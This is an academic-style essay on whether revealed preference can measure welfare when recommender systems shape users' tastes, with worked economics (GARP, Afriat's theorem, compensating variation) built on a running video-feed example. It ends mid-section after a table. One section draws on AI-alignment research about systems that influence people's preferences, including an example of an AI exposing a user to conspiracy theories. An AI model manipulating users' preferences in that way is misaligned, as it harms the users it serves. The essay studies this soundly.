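# Revealed preference and welfare when people and adaptive systems shape preferences together

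## From choices to preferences to welfare, and what influence changes

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people prefer from what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to explain what people buy without measuring anything in their minds. Economists later used the same kind of evidence in welfare economics, the study of whether a policy or a market leaves people better or worse off. If a person picks one thing over another she could have had, many economists conclude that she is better off with the thing she picked.

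That conclusion looks safest when her tastes are settled before she chooses, and less safe when the supplier of the options also changes her tastes. Teachers, advertisers and friends have always done some of this. Recommender systems, the software that selects which videos or products each user sees, may do it every day, and they adjust the selection to what the user did before.

Ines opens a video app most evenings. One night in January, the feed shows her a cooking lesson, a history documentary and a clip of a street fight, and she taps the cooking lesson. An observer could infer that she preferred it to the other two that evening, and from that preference, that her evening went better than it would have with either of the others. The inference from choice to preference can fail because of a misleading thumbnail or a slip of the thumb. The inference from preference to welfare can fail even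 if Ines did prefer the cooking lesson, because people sometimes want what does them no good.

A person's revealed preference is the ranking of options that economists infer from her choices. Her tastes, written as θ (theta) in formulas, are whatever state of her determines how she ranks options at a given time. Her welfare is how well things go for her, and there is no agreement on what that consists of.

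### How a theory of demand became a theory of welfare

In 1938 Samuelson set out to explain what people buy, not to assess their welfare. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that the buyer supposedly maximised, but by then few believed it could be measured. Samuelson thought this left the explanation circular, because the evidence that something had more utility for a buyer was the very purchase that utility was meant to explain. He proposed to start from the purchases themselves. Wong, in *New theory*, quotes two follow-up papers of the same year, in which Samuelson described his work as a theory of consumer behaviour resting on three postulates and as a "new postulational base" that recovered everything in the older analysis. The postulates restrict what a person buys as prices and income vary, without mentioning what is good for her.

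Samuelson still took this view three decades later, when he compared the economist's maximising consumer with Galileo's ball in his 1970 Nobel lecture. The ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain physical quantity. This description helps physicists predict where the ball will go, without implying that the ball is trying to achieve anything. On this reading, "Ines maximises her utility" is a compact summary of what she will tap next, and an economist can learn nothing from it about her welfare.

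The step to welfare came partly through deliberate argument and partly, it seems, through loose retelling. Econlib's short biography, *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, says the 1938 article aimed to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her "better off". That goes well beyond what the passages in Wong support. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the free-market Austrian school, made the connection to welfare explicit. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), he proposed to rebuild the theories of utility and welfare on what he called demonstrated preference. Rothbard worked outside the mainstream, but mainstream economists came to take a similar approach. According to Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, inferring welfare from choice has been the dominant approach to normative questions in economics for well over half a century.

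Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that revealed preference is a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. These are distinct theories rather than one theory revised over time, so an economist can accept a version that only predicts demand and reject every version used to judge how well people's lives are going.

### The premises that join choice to welfare

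Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, asks what a person has to believe in order to get from choice to welfare, and he finds three premises in standard practice:

1. Each of us is the best judge of our own well-being.
2. Coherent, stable preferences govern those judgments.
3. Our preferences guide our choices, so that when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

His illustration is a policy that leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether she is better off looks like a matter of opinion. Grant the premises, and an economist can swap that question for a factual one: would Norma choose the salad over the sandwich? If she would, she is better off with it. The exchange is what makes the premises attractive, since economists know how to study choices and have no special expertise in the good life. (The textbook that Samuelson wrote with William Nordhaus tells students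 that normative questions have no right or wrong answers. Bernheim quotes it as an example of an attitude that excuses a lack of rigour.)

Bernheim gives two reasons for treating Norma as the best judge of her own welfare. The first, from classical liberalism, is that her view of her life should count most because the life is hers. The second is that experience is private, so she knows how she feels and everyone else has to guess. He then qualifies the premise by separating direct judgments, about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she misremembers that the yellow box holds bananas, when it actually holds pears and the red box holds apples. Her indirect judgment about the boxes is wrong, and her choice counts as an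 error because she would rather have apples than pears, a direct judgment that we have no reason to doubt. Bernheim holds that behavioural economics, the study of how real choices depart from the textbook model, has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones.

He is less committed to the premise that preferences are stable. He thinks people probably do not have a finished ranking of preferences, and instead weigh the many sides of an experience against each other when they have to choose. This doubt is about how firm Norma's tastes are even when no one is trying to change them, and it leaves open where they came from.

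### The loop

An adaptive system is one that changes what it offers a person in response to that person's past behaviour. Ines's feed is an example. Let m stand for the record that the software keeps of her. One evening, number t, then runs through four steps:

- The software picks a menu from its record: Mₜ = f(mₜ).
- Ines chooses by her tastes: cₜ is the option in Mₜ that θₜ ranks highest.
- The choice updates the record: mₜ₊₁ = g(mₜ, Mₜ, cₜ).
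- The exposure updates her tastes: θₜ₊₁ = h(θₜ, Mₜ, cₜ).

Engineers write the functions f and g, but h is part of Ines's psychology, and nobody has written it down. Over many evenings, her tastes come to depend on menus that depended on her earlier choices, which depended on her earlier tastes. A preference formed this way is co-produced, meaning neither Ines nor the software alone accounts for it.

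Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe the same cycle across whole populations. Companies train recommenders on users' choices, and the recommenders then influence the choices used in the next round of training. They grant that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always steered people, but they think the influence is now larger in scale, faster and more personalized, and that platforms now record every suggestion and response.

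Each step of the loop affects the three premises differently. The menu step mostly weakens the premise that people judge best. The software narrows the catalogue to the three videos it shows Ines, so her tap can show at most that the cooking lesson was the best of those three. It also controls what she sees of each video before she chooses, usually a title and a still image, so the videos are closed boxes like the ones that fooled Norma. Ines may know which kinds of video she enjoys and still be wrong about what a particular video contains.

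The weak point in the choice step is the premise that preferences guide choices. Many feeds start the next video automatically. Autoplay is what economists call a frame, a feature of the choice situation that can alter the choice without altering the options. If Ines watches a fourth clip because it had already started, or because she is too tired at midnight to put the phone down, her viewing is poor evidence that she was seeking her own benefit.

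The record step changes nothing in Ines, so it threatens no premise directly, but it assumes that choices reveal preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that recommenders work mainly from behaviour, and that companies have widely dropped systems that include users' own ratings because these predict behaviour less well. The system therefore records an evening of autoplay as evidence that the viewer liked what played, and the next menu reflects it. Data can become badly distorted in this way even if tastes stay the same. Pedreschi and colleagues recount a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which a program sends police to the districts with the most predicted crime, the officers find more crime where they patrol, and their reports feed the next prediction. The program keeps sending officers back to the same districts,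 and the recorded distribution of crime ends up far from the historical one. Greater police presence was enough to change the records, even without a change in crime itself. A feed could likewise come to record Ines as a lover of street fights mainly because it offered her little else.

The exposure step is the one that threatens the premise of stable preferences, which is why adaptive systems are treated as a separate problem. Suppose that by June Ines taps the fight before the cooking lesson. If one fixed ranking had produced all her choices, her choices in January and June would agree, and economists have exact tests for whether a single ranking could have produced a set of choices. If θ has changed, both taps may reflect her tastes at the time. That also calls into question the premise that Ines is the best judge of her own well-being, because her judgment in January conflicts with her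 judgment in June.

It is hard to say how strong the exposure step is on real platforms. Franklin and colleagues cite psychological research in which behaviour precedes the matching preference, and they regard preference and behaviour as causes of each other. However, their article is a call for research and contains no measurements of its own. Pedreschi and colleagues explain that measurements are scarce because the available data typically record what users chose but not the recommendations they saw beforehand, and because outsiders do not know how often companies retrain their systems on those choices.

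### Influence, and the baseline it requires

That Ines's tastes moved between January and June does not establish that the feed moved them. She might have tired of cooking anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the question "relative to what?" and answer it with a pair of definitions. They model a person and an AI system as a sequence of steps. At each step the system takes an action, and the action can alter both the outside situation and the person's θ. They then imagine a policy of inaction, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing ("noop" is programmers' shorthand for "no operation"). The natural evolution of the person's tastes is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on that would result from inaction. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

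P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Under this definition, a child who outgrows cartoons that no one took away has changed without being influenced. A feed that sustains an enthusiasm which would otherwise have faded does influence θ, even though θ stays the same. Carroll and colleagues deliberately count unintended side effects, so even a system acting at random influences a person if its actions happen to divert her tastes. Because the definition compares distributions, observing Ines alone cannot show whether the system influenced her. Someone has to estimate how she, or people like her, would have developed without it.

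Carroll and colleagues let θ cover anything that affects how a person evaluates an action, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from human feedback cannot separate these. They add that a change of belief, or not wanting breakfast just after eating it, should probably not count as a change in what a person values. Influence on θ may therefore mean only that someone learned a fact.

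Choosing a baseline is harder. A video feed has no obvious "do nothing" option, since an app that shows no videos is a different product. Carroll and colleagues list the substitutes researchers have used: a feed in reverse chronological order, a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all. The choice among them can determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after six months of the personalised feed Ines would pick the fight over the cooking lesson on 40 evenings in 100. She would have picked it on 30 evenings with a chronological feed of the accounts she follows, because two of her friends post fights, on 15 with random videos, and on 5 with no app. The personalised feed has then raised her taste for fights by 10, 25 or 35 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If her friends posted fights all day, so that the chronological feed would have brought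 her to 60, the personalised feed has lowered her taste for fights by 20 points compared with the chronological feed.

These numbers are answers to different questions, so no further measurement would show which one is the real influence. A regulator deciding whether to require chronological feeds needs the comparison with a chronological feed, while Ines needs the comparison with no app if she is deciding whether to delete it. The starting date matters too. If the baseline begins this January and she has used the app for five years, her "initial" tastes already include the feed's earlier effects. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of choosing a baseline. In one of their examples, about clickbait, they had to choose ordinary news as the inactive option, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

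Researchers running real experiments make the same decision, sometimes without saying so. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an experiment by Huszár and colleagues in which Twitter kept some users on a reverse-chronological timeline and gave others the personalised one. Personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and it amplified mainstream right-wing parties more than mainstream left-wing ones. This is good evidence of how ranking changes the content people see, compared with chronological order, but it doesn't show whether their political preferences changed.

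### Influence and welfare come apart

It is tempting to treat influence as the harm and to ask only how to prevent it. Four cases count against that.

Ines takes a statistics course with a good tutor and comes to enjoy proofs that once bored her. The tutor's influence has made her better off. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be to change the person. Suppose the feed also gradually leads Ines to want clips that leave her angry and suspicious of her neighbours. This influence makes her worse off, and most criticism of recommenders is about cases like it.

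The remaining cases involve no influence. Suppose Ines craved fight clips before she installed the app and would have gone on craving them just as much without it. The feed shows her these clips until two in the morning, and she sleeps badly for a month. Her θ has followed its natural course, so under the definition nothing has influenced her, yet she is worse off. The premise that she chooses to benefit herself has failed, and a company could do this to her every night while passing the strictest test for influence. In the last case, the feed may show her how to mend a dripping tap on the evening she needs it, which benefits her without changing her tastes.

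An audit that looks only for influence would therefore flag the tutor and clear the feed that keeps Ines from sleeping. We also can't always tell the two kinds of influence apart by what the person reports wanting. Carroll and colleagues give two examples. In one, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before exposure, he scores being left alone at 10 and being exposed at −100. Afterwards, he scores being left alone at −100 and being exposed at 100. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. The scores and the way each person's state changes are the same in both examples. Yet Carroll and colleagues expect readers to side with Bob as he was before the system acted, and to be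 at least somewhat inclined to side with Diana as she is after the nudge.

They acknowledge that a fuller description might distinguish the two, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant as a score. The missing information includes whether the new beliefs are true, how exercise affects Diana's health, and how the system brought the change about. Franklin and colleagues give the last of these the most weight. They distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, and they hold that people have preferences about how others may change them. By that standard, Diana's case depends on whether she would accept being nudged in this way, which cannot be determined from her scores for the nudge before and after it.

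## What consistent choices prove

Anyone with access to Ines's account can see her choices but can't observe her tastes directly. If she makes all of those choices according to one fixed ranking, they must be consistent with one another. Between 1938 and 1982, economists worked out exactly what that consistency requires, mostly by studying shoppers.

### Three axioms

Shopping is the simplest case because prices and a budget determine what the buyer could have had instead. Suppose Ines's app charged for each video. On occasion t, pₜ lists the price of each kind of video, and she buys the bundle xₜ, which lists the quantity of each kind. The bundle costs pₜ·xₜ, the sum of each price times its quantity. If pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, she could have afforded the bundle xₛ but bought xₜ instead. Economists take this to reveal that she likes xₜ at least as much as xₛ, and they write xₜ R xₛ. If xₛ would have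 cost less, so that pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ, they infer a strict preference and write xₜ P xₛ, because she could have bought xₛ and had money left for something more.

Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 concerns two bundles at a time:

If xₜ R xₛ and the bundles differ, then not xₛ R xₜ.

In words, if Ines ever buys one bundle when she could afford another, she never buys the other when she could afford the first. The axiom misses longer circles. Ines might buy cooking when she could have had history, history when she could have had fights, and fights when she could have had cooking, at prices that each time put the third kind out of reach. She has then reversed no single pair, yet no ranking can put each of the three above the next. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out circles of any length:

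There is no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K R x₁ in which each bundle differs from the next.

Both axioms assume that Ines has a single favourite within every budget. Suppose all videos cost 1 euro, and she buys four cooking lessons and two fight clips one week, then two lessons and four clips the next. Either bundle costs 6 euros, so she has chosen each when she could have had the other, and both axioms count that as a violation. She may simply like them equally. Hal Varian's generalized axiom of 1982, known as GARP, allows for ties:

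If x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K, then not x_K P x₁.

If a chain of purchases leads from one bundle to another, Ines never buys the last bundle at prices where the first would have cost strictly less.

### Afriat's theorem

A buyer who always maximises the same utility function and always prefers more to less must satisfy GARP. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) give a short proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Each R in a chain means the bundle on its left has at least as much utility as the bundle on its right, and each P means it has strictly more. A circle containing a P would therefore require some bundle to have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

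The converse is much less obvious, and Sydney Afriat proved it in 1967. For any finite list of purchases, the following three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. For each purchase t there is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U fits the purchases, meaning that each xₜ gives at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could then have afforded.

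Economists call a function of this kind well-behaved. It has no jumps, it increases with the amount of any good, and the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

The inequalities in the second statement connect the other two. One can read uₜ as the utility of purchase t and λₜ as the utility of an extra euro at the time. Under the inequality, another bundle's utility can exceed uₜ by at most the value of the extra money that bundle would have cost at the prices of purchase t. A bundle that would have cost less must have lower utility. If no chain circles back through a strict link, one can work through the purchases, choosing each number based on those already chosen.

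Given the numbers, the utility function follows from a formula:

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

At the bundle xₜ, the term for purchase t equals uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that no other term is smaller, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any other bundle Ines could have afforded on that occasion cost no more than xₜ, so its term for purchase t is at most uₜ. Since U is the smallest of the terms, its value for that bundle is also at most uₜ. Her actual purchase was therefore the best she could afford according to U, as the third statement requires.

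The theorem makes GARP easy to check, because the inequalities are linear and a computer can solve them quickly. (It assumes goods that divide without limit, and videos come whole. Dziewulski and colleagues report that the result survives if the buyer can also spend money on at least one divisible good, even one that the economist does not observe.)

The test also needs an assumption about wanting more. Without one, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, every possible list of purchases passes, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. A weak version is enough, namely that every bundle has a better one close to it. This is harmless for most household budgets but less obviously true of videos at midnight, when Ines might prefer none.

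### A record that fails and a record that passes

Ines has 10 euros a week to spend on cooking lessons and fight clips. In January, a lesson costs 2 euros and a clip costs 1, and she buys 4 lessons and 2 clips. In June, a lesson costs 1 euro and a clip costs 2, and she buys 2 lessons and 4 clips.

Her January purchase cost 2×4 + 1×2 = 10 euros, and the June bundle would have cost 2×2 + 1×4 = 8. She turned down a cheaper bundle, so her choice reveals a strict preference for (4, 2). In June she spent 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 euros when the January bundle would have cost 1×4 + 2×2 = 8, which reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). Together, the two purchases violate all three axioms. They also violate Afriat's inequalities, which require u for June to be at most u for January minus 2λ, and vice versa, so each u would have to be smaller than the other.

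In 1973, Afriat proposed a measure of how badly such data fail GARP. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than the fraction e of what the buyer spent. In the notation of *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), xₜ Rᵉ xₛ holds if e pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, and the strict relation Pᵉ holds if the inequality is strict. Lowering e discards comparisons, so the contradictions disappear once e is low enough. Afriat's efficiency index is the least upper bound of the values of e at which GARP holds.

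In each of the two weeks, Ines had 10 euros and rejected a bundle that cost 8. Both strict preferences hold as long as 10e > 8. At e = 0.8 they become ties, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.8.

The usual interpretation is that she wasted up to a fifth of her budget. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) makes this precise. For a given utility function, it compares what the buyer spent in each period with the least she could have spent to be equally satisfied, and takes the worst period. It then looks for the utility function that makes this worst case as small as possible. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a similar reading in terms of cost and mentions a more psychological one, in which the buyer cannot tell similar bundles apart. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out a technical flaw in the index, which can equal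 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose both kinds of video had cost 1 euro in January. The bundles (4, 2) and (2, 4) would then both have cost 6 euros, and with June unchanged GARP would still fail. But any e below 1 removes the January comparison and therefore the contradiction, so the index would equal 1.

Waste is only one explanation of the 0.8, and it assumes that Ines had a single ranking and twice failed to follow it. Suppose instead that in January she liked to spend 80% of her budget on lessons and 20% on clips, and that by June these shares had swapped. A standard utility function, Cobb–Douglas, represents such tastes. Then she bought what she wanted both times and wasted nothing. Her tastes might have changed because the feed wore down her patience for anything slower than a fight clip, or because she took up boxing and learned to follow what the fighters were doing. The first change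 might well be bad for her and the second good, but the purchases and the index are the same in both cases, so failing the test is not in itself evidence of harm.

Now change the prices and the purchases. In January a lesson costs 1 euro and a clip costs 2, and Ines buys (6, 2). In June a lesson costs 2 euros and a clip costs 1, and she buys (2, 6). Each bundle cost 10 euros when she bought it and would have cost 14 in the other week. She never turned down anything she later bought, so the purchases reveal no preference between the two bundles, and GARP holds. Afriat's inequalities have an easy solution, with both u's equal to 0 and both λ's equal to 1. Writing a for lessons and b for clips, the formula gives

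U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, minus 10

Both of her purchases score 0, and nothing else that she could have afforded scores higher.

This record could therefore have come from one fixed ranking or from a change of tastes. In January Ines spent 60% of her money on lessons, and in June 40%. If she divides her budget in fixed shares whatever the prices, as Cobb–Douglas buyers do, her January tastes would have led her to buy (3, 4) at June's prices. She bought (2, 6) instead, on this account because her tastes had shifted towards fights. The shift happened to run in the same direction as the price change, so her choices don't contradict each other.

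No record could have excluded this second account, since a person whose tastes may change without limit might buy anything at any time. Purchases can therefore refute a single stable ranking but cannot prove one. A pass should raise our confidence more when the buyer could easily have failed. If Ines's June budget in the failing example had been 30 euros, with the example's prices kept the same, she could have bought anything in June that she could afford in January and had money left over. She could not have afforded in January anything that used up her June budget. No pair of purchases could then have broken the axiom, so a pass would have been no evidence of a stable ranking. Passing across dozens of budgets that overlap enough for choices to break the axiom is much better evidence.

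Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing Is Revealed Preference?*, addresses two such complaints, that the test predicts little when the data pass and that it does not explain what went wrong, or which way tastes moved, when they fail. He argues that newer methods answer both and give a natural description of changing tastes. These methods need assumptions about how tastes may change, because the axioms contain none. No version of the test shows whether a stable ranking is good for the person who has it. Ines's choices could pass perfectly even if they reflected a lasting craving for the fight clips that keep her awake.

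### From a utility function to a sum of money

Welfare economists do not stop at finding a utility function that fits. They use it to put a price on what a policy does for someone. Let E(p, u) be the smallest sum that buys utility u at prices p, and suppose that prices change from p₀ to p₁, which takes Ines from utility u₀ to u₁ while her budget stays the same. There are two standard measures of her gain:

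- The compensating variation is E(p₁, u₁) − E(p₁, u₀), the sum one could take from her after the change while leaving her as well off as she was before it.
- The equivalent variation is E(p₀, u₁) − E(p₀, u₀), the sum that would do as much for her as the change if she received it instead.

If the change makes her worse off, both are negative.

If the price of a clip in the passing example falls from 2 euros to 1 while a lesson stays at 1, Ines can buy five of each with her 10 euros, which raises her utility from 10 to 15. These utilities leave out the constant 10 from the function above, which doesn't affect the ranking. Reaching 15 at the old prices would have cost 15 euros, so the equivalent variation is 5 euros. Reaching 10 at the new prices takes three and a third of each, which cost 6.67 euros, so the compensating variation is 3.33 euros.

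The same two purchases also fit the account on which her tastes changed, and that account gives other figures for the same fall in price:

| Tastes used for the calculation | Equivalent variation | Compensating variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking, from Afriat's formula | €5.00 | €3.33 |
| January's tastes, 60% on lessons | €3.20 | €2.42 |
| June's tastes, 40% on lessons | €5.16 | €3.40 |

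The purchases give us no reason to choose one row over another. Even an economist who is sure that tastes are fixed faces some of this uncertainty, because many utility functions besides Afriat's fit a short record. If tastes are fixed, more data can help, and Blundell reports methods that put tight bounds on welfare costs. But we couldn't use more data of the same kind to decide whether to value the cheaper clips by Ines's January tastes or her June tastes.

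Calculating these sums also requires assuming that a bundle with higher U is better for Ines. Afriat's theorem guarantees only that U ranks her purchases above what she turned down. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* points out that revealed preference theory treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of choice, with no content of its own such as pleasure. When economists interpret U as welfare, they put content back into it, relying on premises like those Bernheim lists.

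The legal scholar Kreitner illustrates the effect of this assumption in *Anti-preferences*. A diner orders chicken, the waiter brings steak by mistake, and she enjoys the steak far more than she would have enjoyed the chicken. The mistake makes her better off if welfare is pleasure, but worse off if welfare is strictly the satisfaction of preferences, since a utility function fitted to her order would assign the steak a lower value than the chicken. Kreitner still thinks preference satisfaction is a workable guide to welfare when we can infer both preference from choice and welfare from preference. Where either inference fails, he thinks economists should use it with extreme caution or not at all.

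### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked the assumption in *Rational Fools* (1977). According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, his argument depends on distinguishing three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In his example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a person learns that others are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, her concern is sympathy, and she is better off when the torture ends. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, her concern is commitment. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", because acting on it may leave her own welfare unchanged or reduce it.

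Such choices can be consistent. Suppose Ines buys fight clips every week, without enjoying them, because the fees pay for an injured boxer's treatment. Her purchases satisfy GARP, and a utility function fits them. If the price of a clip doubles and the boxer's share stays the same, the compensating variation records a loss to Ines, although most of the loss falls on the boxer. Counting her wish to help him as one of her preferences is fine for predicting what she buys, but a preference in this wide sense no longer has to track how well her own life goes, and the welfare calculation needs one that does. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces Sen's complaint that economists give a person one ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and her actual behaviour. The problem matters more for some choices than for others, since commitment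 probably explains much of what people give to charity but little of what they watch late at night.

Sixteen years later Sen questioned the idea of consistency itself. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea is "essentially confused", because nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. His best-known example concerns a guest at dinner. One apple is left in the bowl, and she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for taking nothing, y for the first apple and z for the other, and let C(S) be what she chooses from the menu S:

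C({x, y}) = {x}, but C({x, y, z}) = {y}

She chooses x when y is available and y when x is available, which breaks the version of the weak axiom that applies to menus without prices. Yet her behaviour is not odd. Acts, unlike sentences, can contradict each other only once someone specifies what the person was trying to achieve by them.

The menu can also change what a person knows. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea and she accepts. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She still likes tea, but she has learned something about her host from the second offer. A feed's menus can carry information in the same way. Ines might watch a cooking lesson if the app offered it alone, but close the app if the lesson appeared next to a video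 of a man being beaten, because of what that implied about the app. An economist who had only the record of her taps would think her attitude to cooking lessons had reversed.

### Redescribing the options

Defenders of the axioms can reply that the guest never faced the same option twice, because taking the last apple is different from taking an apple while another remains. Hudík points out in *When x Becomes xү* that two choices are inconsistent only if the options stay the same from one menu to the next. He adds that choice theorists have no systematic test for whether the options have stayed the same, and have relied on intuition and skill in building models.

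The reply is right about the apple, but the same device would make any behaviour count as consistent. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) works through Sen's examples and finds that once the description of each option includes the menu it came from, one menu can no longer be treated as a subset of another. The consistency condition then holds vacuously, since it never has two choices to compare. If Ines's fight clip in June counts as a different good from her fight clip in January, her record no longer violates the condition. When options can be redescribed freely, we learn nothing about a chooser from the fact that their choices satisfy the axioms.

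Bossert and Suzumura try to account for Sen's cases with a smaller concession. They keep the description of the apples unchanged and add a list of what a norm forbids, here taking y from the menu {x, y}. A choice then only has to be at least as good as the permitted options, so the guest's two choices fit a single ranking in which an apple is better than nothing. But the list can forbid almost anything, as long as it leaves at least one permitted option on every menu. An economist could list everything the person did not choose as forbidden, and any behaviour would again count as consistent. To use the method honestly, she needs independent evidence that the guest follows the norm, such as the guest's own account, which is the kind of outside information Sen said she would need.

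Others have proposed principles to limit redescription. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes a proposal by John Broome, under which two outcomes count as different when some difference between them would justify a preference for one of them, and otherwise count as the same. Under this rule, the last apple counts as different because manners are a reason, while a clip that differs only in the date presumably would not. Schwarz disagrees with the rule because someone may irrationally prefer one of two outcomes when reason requires indifference between them. Even if one accepts the rule, a record of choices is not enough to apply it, because one must also judge which preferences are rational. Decision theory does not supply that judgment. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that the standard theory assumes a problem's description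 already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so cannot assess whether the description is legitimate.

Redescribing the options creates another problem when tastes may have changed. If we call June's fight clip a new good, Ines's two purchases no longer conflict, but we can no longer compare them either. A utility function fitted to her January purchases would assign no value to June's clips, so we could not use it to judge whether the months since had left her better or worse off. If she wants those months assessed, someone has to treat the options as the same goods throughout and accept that her choices may conflict.

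## The case for trusting choices even when tastes are shaped

If the feed changed Ines's tastes between January and June, someone might conclude that her June choices deserve less weight. Economists argued over that conclusion long before feeds existed, mostly in disputes about advertising.

### Wants that people learn

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants it then satisfies. He called this the dependence effect. He thought that a want was a poor reason for making a product if the firm making it had also created the want through advertising and salesmanship. He concluded that a rich country would lose little by not producing more of such goods, and could spend more on public services.

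Three years later Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that other people shape most of our wants but denied that this makes those wants less important. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything by living among others who already provide and enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels, for example, until novels existed. If learned wants had little value, then literature, music and painting would have little value too, and so would teaching pupils to enjoy poetry.

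This shows that a want isn't unimportant just because it is learned. It doesn't show that any particular learned want is important, since a craving for fight clips is as learned as a taste for Jane Austen.

Hayek also thought Galbraith exaggerated the power of producers. Each producer tries to shape what people want, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from one another. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he denied that any producer could. The concession matters here because he was writing about firms that advertised to everyone at once and could not watch how each person responded or choose what she saw next.

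### Fixed tastes and changing skills

George Stigler and Gary Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took a more radical line. They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and to explain every apparent change of taste by a change in prices or incomes. On their account, people do not enjoy market goods directly. A household combines goods, time and skill to produce the things it enjoys, such as the appreciation of music:

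M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening, and S is skill, which they call consumption capital. Listening today adds to S, so an hour of listening produces more appreciation later. Because each unit of appreciation then takes less time, people consume more of it. A listener who seems to love Mozart more every year has the same tastes as before, but her greater skill lets her get more appreciation from each hour.

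With heroin, the capital shrinks. Each use reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so she needs more of the drug to feel the same euphoria. If she cuts back on euphoria only slightly as it becomes more expensive, she uses more heroin but feels less euphoria.

Both processes could explain why Ines watches more boxing. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Hours per unit of enjoyment | Units enjoyed per week | Hours watched per week |
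|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| June, if she has learned to follow the boxing | ½ | 12 | 6 |
| June, if the clips have lost their effect | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Her viewing rises from four hours to six in both cases, but her enjoyment triples in one and falls by a quarter in the other. Stigler and Becker suggest telling the cases apart by how strongly enjoyment responds to its cost. They take a strong response as a sign of beneficial addiction and a weak one as a sign of harmful addiction. In the learning case, halving the cost triples her enjoyment, while in the other, doubling the cost removes only a quarter of it. Economists would have to estimate this response separately from other changes in price.

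On this account, choice keeps its authority even in a harmful addiction, provided that the person accurately foresees the later effects. If she foresees what heroin will do to her and takes it anyway, she is better off than if someone had stopped her. Stigler and Becker do not show that users have this foresight. Their argument for fixed tastes is about method, since they concede that the hypothesis cannot be directly proved and ask economists to adopt it because it explains more. One can agree with them and still think that something in Ines has changed. Her skill affects how she ranks a boxing match against a cooking lesson, so it is part of θ as defined in this subject. Stigler and Becker give a good explanation of why θ changed, but they do not show that it stayed fixed.

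### Addiction as a plan

Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their consumer has the same utility function throughout her life. It depends on what she consumes now and on a stock built up by past consumption, which wears off if she abstains. A good is addictive if a larger stock makes her want more of it now, an effect called reinforcement. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also leaves her worse off at any given level of consumption, which is called tolerance. She knows about these effects and takes them into account when she plans her consumption.

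Take two months of Ines's life, again with invented scores. January is lonely and February is ordinary.

| | Watches fights | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | −3 |
| February, if she did not watch in January | 3 | 4 |
| February, if she watched in January | 1 | −2 |

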